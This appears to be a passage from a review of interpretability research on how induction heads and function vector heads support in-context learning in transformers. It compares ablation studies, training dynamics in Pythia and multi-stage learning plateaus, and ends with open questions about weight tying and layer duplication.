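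Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads, and vice versa. Each prompt contained ten examples and a new query. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it much more, and the difference was greater in larger models. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head were about equally important.

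Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached a different conclusion. Removing a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the models gained little from the examples once these heads were removed. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that do both jobs. The choice of task may also matter, because abstract patterns may depend more on matching earlier items. Other heads can compensate for missing induction heads, as in the small networks of Singh and colleagues, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that induction heads are unimportant.

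The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues. When Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of by task accuracy, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues found therefore does not apply to every kind of in-context learning.

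The two kinds of head also develop differently. In the Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and increased gradually until the end of training. Accuracy on the tasks began to improve when the induction heads appeared and then kept improving gradually.

Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a step towards function vector heads. To test this, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs to go through this step.

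### Several jumps instead of one

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) extended Reddy's task so that copying a label from the context isn't enough. Each item has a different label in each of three tasks, so owls might be BLUE in the first, RED in the second and GREEN in the third. Each sequence shows four items labelled according to one task, followed by a query that isn't among them. The network has to infer the task from the four pairs and recall the query's label in that task.

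A two-layer network with one head per layer learned this in three stages:

| Accuracy | What the network uses | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The query only | The query attends to itself in both layers |
| About 75% | The query and the labels in the context | The query attends to the labels in the first layer and to itself in the second |
| 100% | The query and the complete pairs | Labels attend to the items before them in the first layer, and the query attends to the labels in the second |

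In the first stage, the network remembers the three possible labels for an owl but can't tell which one applies. The second stage uses the labels without connecting them to their items. To explain why this helps, Minegishi and colleagues analysed a version with two tasks in which each label belongs to only one class per task. If owls are either BLUE or RED, and a fox in the context is already BLUE, the owl must be RED. With K classes, this elimination works in 4/(K − 1) of the sequences, so the accuracy should be

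1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

This is 79% with eight classes and 56% with 32. Networks restricted to the second stage's attention pattern came very close to both values.

The attention measures changed abruptly at each jump in accuracy. The final circuit has the same first step as an induction head, since each label collects information about the item before it. With only one task, accuracy rose in a single jump, as in Reddy's experiments, so a more complex task can have several plateaus, each with its own partial solution.

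With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly. One head came to focus on the query while the other learned to use the pairs. The attention measures still showed marked changes that did not appear in the accuracy curve. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a language model's circuits could likewise change suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth.

They also looked for the final circuit in GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers, using film reviews labelled by sentiment. Labels attended to their reviews mostly in early layers, and the query attended to the labels mostly in later ones, the same order as in the small network. But they studied the model only after it was fully trained and did not remove any heads, so the result does not show that the circuit formed suddenly or that the model depends on it.

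### What remains untested at scale

Research on language models covers how and when induction heads form, and the role of repetition, much better than it covers the cause of the plateau. None of these studies measured whether the readout develops before matching and previous-token attention, as it does in Reddy's formula, and none clamped parts of the circuit throughout the training of a large model. Olsson and colleagues came closest by modifying the keys, but only in models with one or two layers.

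There is some indirect evidence that a circuit forms more easily once its parts exist. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that researchers enlarge during training by duplicating layers. In one three-billion-weight model, the 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training came from four heads in the original four-layer model. Early enlargements disrupted prefix matching, but it recovered quickly. We would expect this if the copied heads didn't have to go through the original plateau again, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

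Some language models may also build induction heads differently. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. The induction head then attends to the position after each copy. This circuit doesn't need previous-token attention, so Reddy's β₁ has no direct counterpart in it. Its two steps still depend on each other, which could produce a plateau, but the plateau's length might follow different formulas.

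Reddy's caveat that weight tying may remove the slow phase is also unresolved. The standard GPT-2 design ties its input and output vectors and Pythia doesn't, yet Aoyama and colleagues fitted both with the same formula. This is only weak evidence that tying has little effect, because the two groups of models also differed in training data and batch size. Even with tied vectors, a model still has to learn to carry the retrieved content to the output. Training the same language model with and without tying, and comparing when matching begins to grow, would test the caveat directly.
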